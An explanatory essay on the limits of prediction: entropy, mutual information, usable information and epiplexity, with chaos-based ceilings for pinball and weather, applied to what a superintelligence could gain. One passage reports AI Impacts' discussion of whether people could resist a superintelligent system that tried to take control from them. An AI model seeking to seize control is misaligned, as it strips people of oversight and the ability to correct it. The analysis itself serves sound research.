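# Estimating how much predictable structure the world offers, and what that implies for the power of a superintelligence

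## The question and the basic ideas needed to answer it

Exploitable signal is the predictable structure in nature or society that an agent could use to get better results, given the data it holds, the computation it can run and the actions open to it. The tides contain a lot of it, so a printed table can give the time of high water a year ahead. A properly run lottery contains none for the people who buy tickets. Most things people care about, such as the weather, an illness, an election or a share price, lie somewhere in between, and usually nobody knows exactly where. "Exploitable signal" has no standard definition, and there is no accepted estimate of the world's total, so every number in this subject needs a statement of what it measures.

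The amount of predictable structure in the world matters for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning an artificial system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks while still obeying the laws of physics. Such a system could gain a lot by finding regularities that people have missed if there are many of them, but less if people have already found most of them.

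The optimistic view of prediction goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. To this mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Philosophers now call this imagined intelligence Laplace's demon. If the world is as predictable as Laplace thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to excel at anything.

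Heninger and Johnson (2023), researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, dispute this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They argue that approximate knowledge of the present does not give approximate knowledge of the future, even if exact knowledge of the present would fix the future exactly. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and some error is always present because instruments have finite precision and quantum mechanics guarantees uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Detailed weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess from the local historical climate. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some abilities have limits that no intelligence can exceed. They assume an agent with arbitrarily large cognitive ability, memory and computing power, so any limit on it also applies to every weaker agent. They grant that the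 statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion is not, and they have no doubt that many tasks leave ample room above human performance.

It is less clear how much this weakens the case for a very powerful AI. Sotala accepts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has real limits, but points out that humans are not necessarily close to them.

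The risk from a superintelligence depends partly on how close people already are to the limits of performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses what chance people would have against a superintelligent system that tried to take control from them. If people, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, already perform close to the best possible level at many of the relevant skills, their disadvantage might not be large. If they perform far below that level, their disadvantage is serious. The page expresses doubt that people with such tools could compete.

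### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach with a given set of information. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. Headroom can be small because the task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that no agent could do it well. AI Impacts illustrates these possibilities with three games.

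Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. An optimal strategy exists there, and no being could behave more intelligently than someone who follows it. Humans are already at this limit, because the strategy is easy to learn and almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Faster computers would only speed up play.

Chess also has an optimal strategy, called minimax search, which follows every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move that guarantees the best result. Hutter considers this infeasible in practice, though he says the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player. The best machine has played better than the best human since 1997, so the headroom above human play is large. It is at least the gap between the strongest human and the strongest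 program, and nobody knows how much better than the program a player could be.

Pinball can be predicted only a short way ahead. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that an error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so even a measurement with atomic precision is useless for prediction after twelve bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than a human could, but neither could predict the thirteenth.

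Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected strongly that a limit on predicting the ball's path is not a limit on the score. One of them relayed a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop only from fatigue. The thread doesn't document this, but the objection holds without it. Heninger himself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Only the task of predicting where the ball will be after twelve bounces has a proven low ceiling, not the task of scoring as many points as possible. I expect the same objection to apply wherever someone derives a limit on forecasting and reports it as a limit on success.

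We also can't infer the limit on prediction from poor human performance. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well (weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants) and badly (clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers). Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while experts in some other fields get so little feedback that they end up hardly better than novices. Parole officers may predict reoffending badly because it is largely unpredictable, or because they get too little feedback to learn the patterns that exist.

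We can know the upper limit on performance without knowing how much extra intelligence it takes to get closer to it. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a sceptical conference paper, describes a small experiment on this using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searched for the best next move in 100 half-finished games it had played against itself, using larger and larger searches. Its choices were compared with the ones it made after examining 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion). Stockfish was as likely to pick a best move after 2²³ positions (about 8 million) as after 2³⁰ (about a billion). Beyond roughly half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

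The paper interprets this as diminishing returns to intelligence, which seems too strong. The experiment used Stockfish to evaluate its own moves, so it could not detect moves that Stockfish misjudges at every depth, and the paper reports that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, beat Stockfish heavily. Small gains per move can also add up to a large advantage over a game. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of the games.

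### Measuring what there is to predict

Games have built-in scores, but most of the world doesn't, so researchers need a general measure of how much there is to predict and how much of it a forecaster has captured. A coin is enough to introduce the usual measures.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

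H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The bias removes a little over half of the uncertainty of a fair toss.

Log loss applies the same formula to a forecaster. After each toss the forecaster pays −log₂ of the probability that he or she gave to what happened, so lower is better. On the 90% coin, different forecasts cost different amounts in the long run:

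| Forecast for heads | Average log loss (bits per toss) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.68 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 |

The correct forecast has an average log loss equal to the entropy, and every other forecast has a higher one. Someone who is 99.9% sure of heads does about as badly as someone who knows nothing about the coin, because each of the rare tails adds so much to the loss. In general, average log loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for the gap between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. Skill can remove the penalty but not the entropy, which is the irreducible uncertainty given what the forecaster knows. If we knew the entropy of next month's unemployment figure, we could subtract it from the average log loss of the best human forecasters to find how many bits of improvement are possible. But nobody knows the true probabilities outside examples like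 the coin.

The other common measure, R², is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, from 0 to 1. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and a coin is drawn at random for each toss. A forecaster who cannot see which coin was drawn has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss, because heads and tails are equally likely. A forecaster who can see the coin has 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the coin's identity and the toss, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 without knowledge of the coin and 0.09 with it, so the best possible prediction using the coin's identity has an R² of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

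So the same forecaster is right 90% of the time, removes 53% of the uncertainty in bits and accounts for 64% of the variance (an R² of 0.64). These measures can differ much more. If the bag holds only the 90% coin, the best forecaster is still right 90% of the time, but the R² is zero because the forecast never changes and so accounts for none of the variation between tosses. A low R² on its own is therefore weak evidence that something is hard to predict.

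These figures also depend on what the forecaster can observe. One LessWrong commenter noted that a robot with a high-speed camera could predict how a coin in flight will land, even though the result is pure chance to a human onlooker. The 0.47 bits are a floor for a forecaster who knows only the coin's bias.

### Limits on the agent and limits in the world

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the computation, memory or energy to work out what its data imply, or because the data do not contain the answer. More computing power helps with the first kind of failure but not the second.

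*Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates both a limit in the agent and a limit in the world. In its chess experiment, the limit is in the agent, because the board shows everything needed to find the perfect move but the search is too long. Its other experiment, on the limit in the world, uses a simple chaotic equation in which each value is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. It tests how far ahead one can forecast the values from a slightly wrong starting value. Making the starting value a million times more accurate moved the point of failure from 49 steps to 74. The paper infers from results like these that superintelligent machines might plan only marginally better than people. That follows only if the tasks that matter resemble this equation, which the paper does not establish.

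One way to separate the two kinds of limit is to imagine an agent with no computational limits at all and see what still defeats it. The standard version is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives simpler environments exponentially more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture. Hutter and Shane Legg built a measure of intelligence on the same idea:

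Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ ranges over all computable environments, V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. The score Υ lies between zero and one, and AIXI has the highest possible score. Because the score is an average over environments, a specialist may still do better than AIXI in a particular one.

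AIXI has unlimited computation, so it fails to predict something only when its data are incomplete or the world is random. After many tosses of the 90% coin, it would settle on a forecast close to 90% and still lose about 0.47 bits per toss, as would any competent human.

Since AIXI has the maximum score, intelligence on this measure has an upper bound. Hutter remarks that at face value this rules out an intelligence explosion, but that the bound may mislead because it depends on the choice of scale. If the best possible chess program has intelligence *I* = 1, rescaling the measure to 1/(1 − *I*) makes the score of a program that approaches perfection grow without limit, although the program plays exactly the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he adds that among agents close to the maximum a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives. A bounded score therefore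 does not show how much difference the remaining distance makes, or how close humans are to the maximum. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out.

AIXI is an imperfect yardstick because no computer can run it, and an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to performance in the actual one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, make both points in *From AGI to ASI*, a long report from Google DeepMind. They define superintelligence roughly as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. Even so, they write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent",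 and they list the theoretical limits that would still apply. The last column below, which is not part of their report, sorts these limits by the distinction between agent and world.

| Limit | What it involves | Where it lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the minimum energy needed to erase information; maximum rates of computation and densities of information | Mostly the agent |
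| Complexity theory | Problems whose computing cost grows too fast to solve exactly | The agent |
| Logic | Questions that no algorithm can decide, and true statements that a formal system cannot prove | The agent |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that no simulation can replace, and that take as long as they take | The world |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nobody can build with finite space and energy; the time and cost of building the rest | The world |
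| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | Both |

Some of these limits are looser than they look, because the bounds from complexity theory often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions frequently do well with a small fraction of the computation. Genewein and colleagues also warn that their list does not easily settle whether any concrete feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The speed of light and the halting problem constrain an attempt to cure ageing, but they don't indicate how many years of life a superintelligence could add. Estimating that requires a limit specific to the task.

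## Stating what is predicted, from what, how far ahead and with how much computation

We can't say how predictable the number 12 bus is until we specify the target, the information set, the horizon and the computing budget. The target is what we forecast, such as whether the next bus comes within ten minutes or the exact second it arrives. The information set is everything the forecaster may know when making the forecast, which might be only the timetable or also the live position of every bus in the city. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and the computing budget is how much calculation the forecaster can do before the answer is due. A commuter predicting next Tuesday's bus from a timetable has a much harder problem than a computer tracking a bus two stops away.

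Once all four are specified, predictability has a definite meaning. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a long review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), defines it as the upper limit of prediction accuracy, which the previous section called the ceiling. To calculate this limit we need a score for which it has a formula, and log loss is the most convenient one.

### The most that any forecaster can gain

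Write X for the information set and Y for the target. Without X, the best forecast is the base rate, meaning the long-run frequency of each outcome, and its average log loss is the entropy H(Y). With X, the forecaster gives the outcome a probability q(Y|X), while the true probability is p(Y|X). The average log loss then splits into the irreducible uncertainty and the penalty from the previous section:

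average of −log₂ q(Y|X) = average of −log₂ p(Y|X) + average of log₂ [p(Y|X) / q(Y|X)]

The first term on the right, H(Y|X), is the irreducible uncertainty. The penalty cannot be negative, because it equals minus the average of log₂(q/p), and that average is at most zero. This follows because the average of q/p is at most 1 and the logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most log₂ 1, which is zero. The penalty is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probabilities.

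The lowest possible loss is therefore H(Y|X), and the greatest possible improvement over the base rate is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This is the mutual information between X and Y. It was 0.53 bits for the previous section's bag of two coins, so someone who sees which coin came out can beat the base rate by at most 0.53 bits per toss in the long run.

In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, Catt (2026) credits this identity to the climate scientist Timothy DelSole, who published it in 2004, and works out its consequences for forecasters. One is what Catt calls the exploitation ratio, which measures how much of the available signal a method captures. Someone who sees the coin but gives its likelier side 80% instead of 90% has an average loss of 0.52 bits per toss. That is 0.48 bits below the 1-bit baseline, out of a possible 0.53, so the ratio is 0.90. Overconfidence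 can lower the ratio more, and a forecaster who says 99% has a ratio of only 0.61.

Better models cannot pass the bound, because they shrink only the penalty. Catt calls this "complexity futility", meaning that once a method gives the true probabilities, only a richer information set can improve it. Before weather satellites, many hurricanes developed unseen over the open ocean, and forecasters struggled to predict where they would reach land. A better model would have had little data to use. Satellites raised the bound by adding the missing observations to X.

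The bound limits a forecaster with a fixed set of data, but an agent that can build instruments, run experiments or buy records can get more. A claim that no superintelligence could predict some outcome therefore has to hold for any data the agent could obtain, which makes it much stronger than a claim about the data people have already collected.

Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, so they can't calculate the bound from their own results, but they can use a long forecasting record to estimate the minimum available signal. DelSole showed in *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* that the mutual information between imperfect forecasts and outcomes cannot exceed the average predictability of the true system. If the forecasts share 0.3 bits with the outcomes, the data behind them held at least 0.3 bits about the outcomes, and possibly far more.

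The size of the gain also depends on the base rate. *What is predictability?*, an explainer from the US climate agency NOAA, uses the example of its author's morning walk, which follows almost the same path every day. The walk is predictable in the everyday sense, but a climate scientist would ask whether anyone can forecast how tomorrow's walk will differ from the usual one. Similarly, a forecast that London will be warmer in July than in January gains a lot over a base rate for the whole year, but nothing over a separate base rate for each month. Two studies of the same system can report very different amounts of signal just because they use different base rates.

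All of this is exact only for log loss. Under other scores, such as squared error, Catt gives inequalities instead of an equality.

### How the signal changes with the horizon

Catt calls the mutual information at a given horizon the forecastability, and its values over all horizons the forecastability profile. The table gives the profiles of three artificial series for a forecaster who knows only the current value. In the first two, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one (0.95 or 0.3) plus random noise. The third is a monthly series that depends on the previous month and on the same month a year earlier. The table's figures are in bits and come from Catt's formulas.

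| Steps ahead | Fraction 0.95 | Fraction 0.3 | Seasonal series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.56 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.06 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |

(Catt's own text describes a longer-lasting signal in the first series than his formula gives. It puts the signal above 0.72 bits through step 10, where the formula yields 0.32.)

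In the table's seasonal series, the signal almost disappears after six months and returns after twelve. This is a problem for any single-number summary of predictability, such as the predictable time horizon that Xu, Bi and colleagues describe, which is how far ahead forecasts stay above a chosen accuracy. A series like this one would cross that threshold more than once. Xu, Bi and colleagues write that if farmers need 80% accuracy and weather forecasts maintain it for ten days, investing heavily in monthly or quarterly forecasts would be of no value to agriculture. But that conclusion depends on the 80% requirement. A seasonal forecast only slightly better than the base rate might still help a farmer choose between two crops.

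Catt gives a similar example in which a monthly series is predictable one to four months ahead and again at eleven to thirteen. Someone who stopped testing at the first failure would wrongly conclude that nothing is predictable from month five onwards. When Catt adds to X an outside indicator that is correlated with the series six to eight months ahead, those three months also become predictable, although the series itself has not changed.

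A profile may also stop applying when the process behind it changes regime, as under a new monetary policy, and estimating a new one takes data from after the change. Within a stable regime, the idea has some empirical support. Catt reports a companion study of more than 42,000 series, in which he estimated the mutual information between past and future from training data alone. Series with more mutual information tended to have lower forecast errors afterwards, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.72 for five of the six sampling frequencies. These correlations are strong enough to sort series roughly into easy and hard to forecast, but too weak to determine the ceiling on a particular series' predictability.

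### Converting R² into bits

Most published results on prediction outside machine learning report R², so it helps to have a conversion. If the data and the target are jointly normal (Gaussian), which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that their relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere, then

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

In the formula, 1 − R² is the share of the variance that the forecast leaves unexplained, so its square root is the typical error of the forecast divided by the typical error of the base rate. Each bit of mutual information halves the typical error. Schneider and Griffies (1999) earlier proposed an information-based measure of predictability for climate research that reduces to the same error ratio in the Gaussian case.

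| R² | Mutual information (bits) | Reduction in typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 90% |

An R² of 0.2, which many social scientists would consider respectable, amounts to only 0.16 bits.

When the Gaussian assumption fails, converting R² to bits can give a figure that is too low or too high. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is the square of X. A linear regression of Y on X has an R² of zero, so the formula gives zero bits, but X determines Y completely and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. For the bag of coins, the formula converts an R² of 0.64 to 0.74 bits, but the true value is 0.53. The Gaussian figure is a lower bound if the target itself follows a bell curve. Catt writes that it is a lower bound for any process with the same correlations, but the coins are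 a counterexample.

### A hundred coin flips

The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel devised an example of how little signal a large body of data can hold. Someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then tosses a biased coin once. The biased coin's probability of heads equals the share of heads in the first 100 tosses. Those 100 tosses are X and the last toss is Y.

To someone who has not seen X, the last toss is like that of a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the share of heads in X is ½ + *d*, and *d* is small, seeing X lowers that entropy by about 2*d*²/ln 2. Over 100 fair tosses the average of *d*² is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so the average reduction is 0.005/0.693, or about 0.007 bits. Gietelink Oldenziel's figure of 0.02 bits is nearly three times too high.

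The 0.007 bits are enough for a forecaster who always picks the side that came up more often in X to be right 54% of the time instead of 50%, and someone who can bet repeatedly might profit from that. Catt claims that when forecastability is near zero, no method can materially improve on the base rate under any score. He relies partly on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the data can shift the forecast probabilities. That limit shrinks only with the square root of the mutual information, so a hundredfold drop in bits may mean only a tenfold drop in the forecaster's edge. Whether an edge is "material" depends on the stakes.

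Gietelink Oldenziel asked how much a forecaster has to know to get this signal. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the forecaster only needs to remember the number of heads. This number is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in X that bears on Y. Its variance is 25, so its entropy is about ½ log₂(2πe × 25), or 4.4 bits. He divides the available signal by this entropy and calls the result predictive efficiency. With the corrected signal, it is below 0.2%.

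Both quantities come from an older field, computational mechanics. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) group all pasts that lead to the same forecast and call each group a causal state. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process, which is 4.4 bits in the coin example. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* records that Shalizi also proposed the same ratio, under the name "efficiency of prediction". *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* proves that the predictive information cannot exceed the statistical complexity, so the ratio is at most 1. According to *Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009), the difference between the two quantities is the information that a forecaster has to store and then erases while forecasting.

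*On the complexity and the information content of cosmic structures* (2016) uses the ratio to find the scale at which the evolution of matter in the universe can be predicted most efficiently. Shalizi's example was a gas, whose temperature and pressure can be predicted far more efficiently than the motions of its molecules.

Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that low efficiency is common in fields such as archaeology and long-term political forecasting, though he gives no measurements. One reply objected that an intelligent agent does very well at the coin task, because a 50/50 forecast is already nearly optimal, and that it can then use its intelligence on other tasks. This seems right. Extra skill is wasted on a low-efficiency task, but an agent can choose to avoid such tasks, so the overall return to intelligence depends on the best tasks open to it.

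The efficiency figure also depends heavily on what the forecaster stores and what is being predicted. A forecaster who remembers only which side came up more often stores one bit and keeps nearly two thirds of the signal, so most of the 4.4 bits go toward the remaining third or so. Now suppose the forecaster has to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of the biased coin instead of the result of one toss. The randomness of single tosses mostly averages out, so the same 100 flips give an R² of about 0.99 and 3.3 bits of signal, and the efficiency rises from below 0.2% to about 76%. Individual events in a field can be close to unpredictable even when their averages are easy to forecast from the same data.

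### Signal that nobody can compute

Statistical complexity measures how much a forecaster has to remember, but it doesn't measure how hard the calculation is. The calculation can be as easy as counting heads in a series of coin flips, or, for a cipher, so hard that no computer could finish it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, ask the reader to imagine a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could try every key until one produced sensible text. To an interceptor with ordinary computers they look like noise. (A key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused is an exception. The encrypted message then contains no information about the content, and unlimited computation would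 not help.)

Data may determine far more than anyone can work out from them. Modern ciphers often stretch a short random key into a long stream of bits that look random. Suppose a 256-bit key produces a billion bits. After the first few hundred bits, probably only one key still fits, so those bits determine all the rest. But finding the key by trial could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The true entropy of such a stream is only the length of the key, yet to any observer limited to polynomial time (the usual formal stand-in for feasible computation), its entropy is almost the full length of the stream. The proof assumes that secure generators of this kind exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

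Xu and colleagues define a version of mutual information that takes such limits into account. They start from a family V of forecasting methods that the agent is able to use, such as all linear regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

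I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed bell-shaped error, it equals R² times the variance of the target, up to a constant factor. R² from a regression therefore measures what linear methods can use, which is why it missed the squared relationship above. The notation has an arrow because usable information can differ in the two directions. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes give usable information about the product, but the product gives almost none about the primes.

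Computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message lets a reader with limited computing power learn an opponent's plans from it. Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on X can raise its mutual information with Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, saying that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information. The theorem still holds because it applies to mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

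The distinction does change the practical advice about summarising data. Catt stresses that a summary can only lower the ceiling on performance. For a forecaster with limited computation, though, a good summary can raise the performance they can reach, and much of machine learning consists of finding such summaries.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure from samples when the quantities are complicated, such as an image and a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues prove that for a suitably restricted family V, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The result holds only for that family, so when a trained model fails to find a pattern, the failure shows only that this kind of model, trained in this way, could not use it.

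The gap between usable and mutual information is the part of the signal that more intelligence could extract without new data. For a cipher, the gap is huge, and even a superintelligence might not close it. But ciphers are a special case, because people design them to resist analysis. We don't know how large the gap is in medicine or economics, or how much of it a realistic amount of computation could close.

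### Epiplexity and the structure left to learn

Usable information concerns one target. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to measure how much an observer with a limited amount of computation can learn from a body of data as a whole.

The definition uses the idea that a good model compresses data. Any program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T can be used to transmit it, by sending the program first and then the data in a code based on those probabilities. The total length is the program's length plus its average log loss on the whole dataset. For the program that minimizes this total, the program's length is the epiplexity of the data, and its log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random.

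A string of alternating zeros and ones has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A long series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since the best program assigns 50% to heads on every toss. The output of a good cipher scores the same as the coin tosses.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the patterns are periodic, and the models soon learned to predict them. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so the estimated entropy was maximal and the estimated epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

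A short conventional program could predict the final row of rule 30 perfectly in well under a second, since updating 64 cells 48 times takes only 3,072 simple operations. The models failed because they had to produce the final row directly and never found the procedure. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only among neural networks, because searching over all programs is impossible. Data can therefore look random to a powerful learner and still be completely predictable with modest computation.

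A further experiment with rule 54 shows that estimated epiplexity can rise and then fall as the computation budget grows. One network again had to give the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation the direct network did better, and its epiplexity at first rose with more training, probably because it was learning the shapes that move across the automaton and what happens when they collide. Past a certain budget the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned the short rule that generates all the rows. Finzi and colleagues consider this drop unusual and expect that more computation normally reveals more structure in natural data.

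In their measurements on real data, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values, and epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total in all three. These figures are rough, because the simpler of their two estimation methods, which adds up how far a model's loss during training lies above its final loss, typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous one. The two methods mostly agree on the ranking.

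The structure a model learns from data with high epiplexity may not be useful for a particular purpose. In a chess experiment, models that saw the final position before the moves learned more structure than models that saw the moves first. After further training, the models that saw the position first were better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving puzzles.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, describes a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices may have a lot of structure to learn from them. If it is also given the program's source code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply, because little structure is left to learn.

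## Deriving a ceiling from physics: pinball, weather and brains

For some physical systems we can calculate how far ahead anyone could predict, even without a record of past forecasts. The calculation works for chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, and it needs three numbers. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which errors grow. The starting error δ is the smallest error the forecaster could achieve in measuring the present state, and the tolerable error Δ is the largest one that still leaves the forecast useful. After a time *t* the starting error has grown to δe^(λ*t*). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

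T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial precision, so every tenfold improvement in the starting measurement extends it by the same amount. If errors double every day, instruments ten times more precise extend the forecast by 3.3 days, and instruments a thousand times more precise extend it by ten.

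If we set δ to the accuracy of today's instruments, the resulting limit applies only to today's forecasters. For the limit to apply to any possible intelligence, δ must be an uncertainty that the laws of physics make unavoidable.

### Pinball

Heninger's fivefold growth per bounce comes from geometry. Heninger considers three round disks with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm, on a flat, frictionless board. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit it at points where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so their paths then diverge by at least 2*d*/R. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the balls are at least (2L/R) × *d* apart, which is five times the original distance.

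Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) then becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it. The formula gives about the same answer, a horizon of 11.9 bounces, with λ = ln 5 = 1.61 per bounce and a tolerable error of 2 cm. The table shows how slowly the horizon grows as the starting error shrinks.

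| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| The size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom (10⁻¹³ m) | 16.2 |
| A ten-millionth of an atom (10⁻¹⁷ m) | 21.9 |

Heninger claims that nobody could ever get past the third row, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely than the diameter of an atom. This seems wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits the product of the errors in position and velocity, and the limit shrinks as the mass grows. For a standard steel ball of about 80 grams moving at a metre per second, the starting error could be as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, as in the last row. Gravitational-wave detectors already register even smaller movements in heavy mirrors. In a real machine, heat, air and rough surfaces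 would probably ruin the prediction much earlier, but those are engineering problems.

The quantum limit for this idealised game is therefore at most about 22 bounces instead of 12. It could be lower, since Heninger's calculation ignores how errors in the ball's direction build up with each bounce. His general point still holds, because his figure for the smallest possible error was off by a factor of ten million, and correcting it changes the ceiling by only ten bounces.

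We can also state the result in bits. If an error of 2 cm makes a prediction useless, then knowing the ball's position to within an atom's width amounts to log₂(2 × 10⁸), or 27.6 bits. Each bounce loses log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so none are left after twelve bounces. A superintelligence that knows the laws of motion perfectly loses bits at the same rate as everyone else, so it can predict further ahead only if it starts with more bits.

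### Weather and the two-week limit

Unlike a pinball player, who can see the whole board, someone forecasting a fluid usually observes only a small part of it. This limits the forecast even if the equations are known exactly. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025) studies this limit for water or air flowing through a channel, where the task is to predict the friction on the wall from the velocity of the flow at a few places. As before, the mutual information between the measurements and the target limits how well any model can predict the target. More measurements don't always help. Two sets of velocities taken close to the wall contained largely the same information, so a model did as well with one as with both. But different components of the velocity predicted the friction better together than each did alone.

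For the atmosphere, researchers estimate λ by running a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measuring how fast the two runs separate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to work of this kind, a 1966 report in which Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, and a starting state ten times more accurate would have added almost 17 days. A five-day doubling time alone therefore doesn't set a limit that better data could never overcome.

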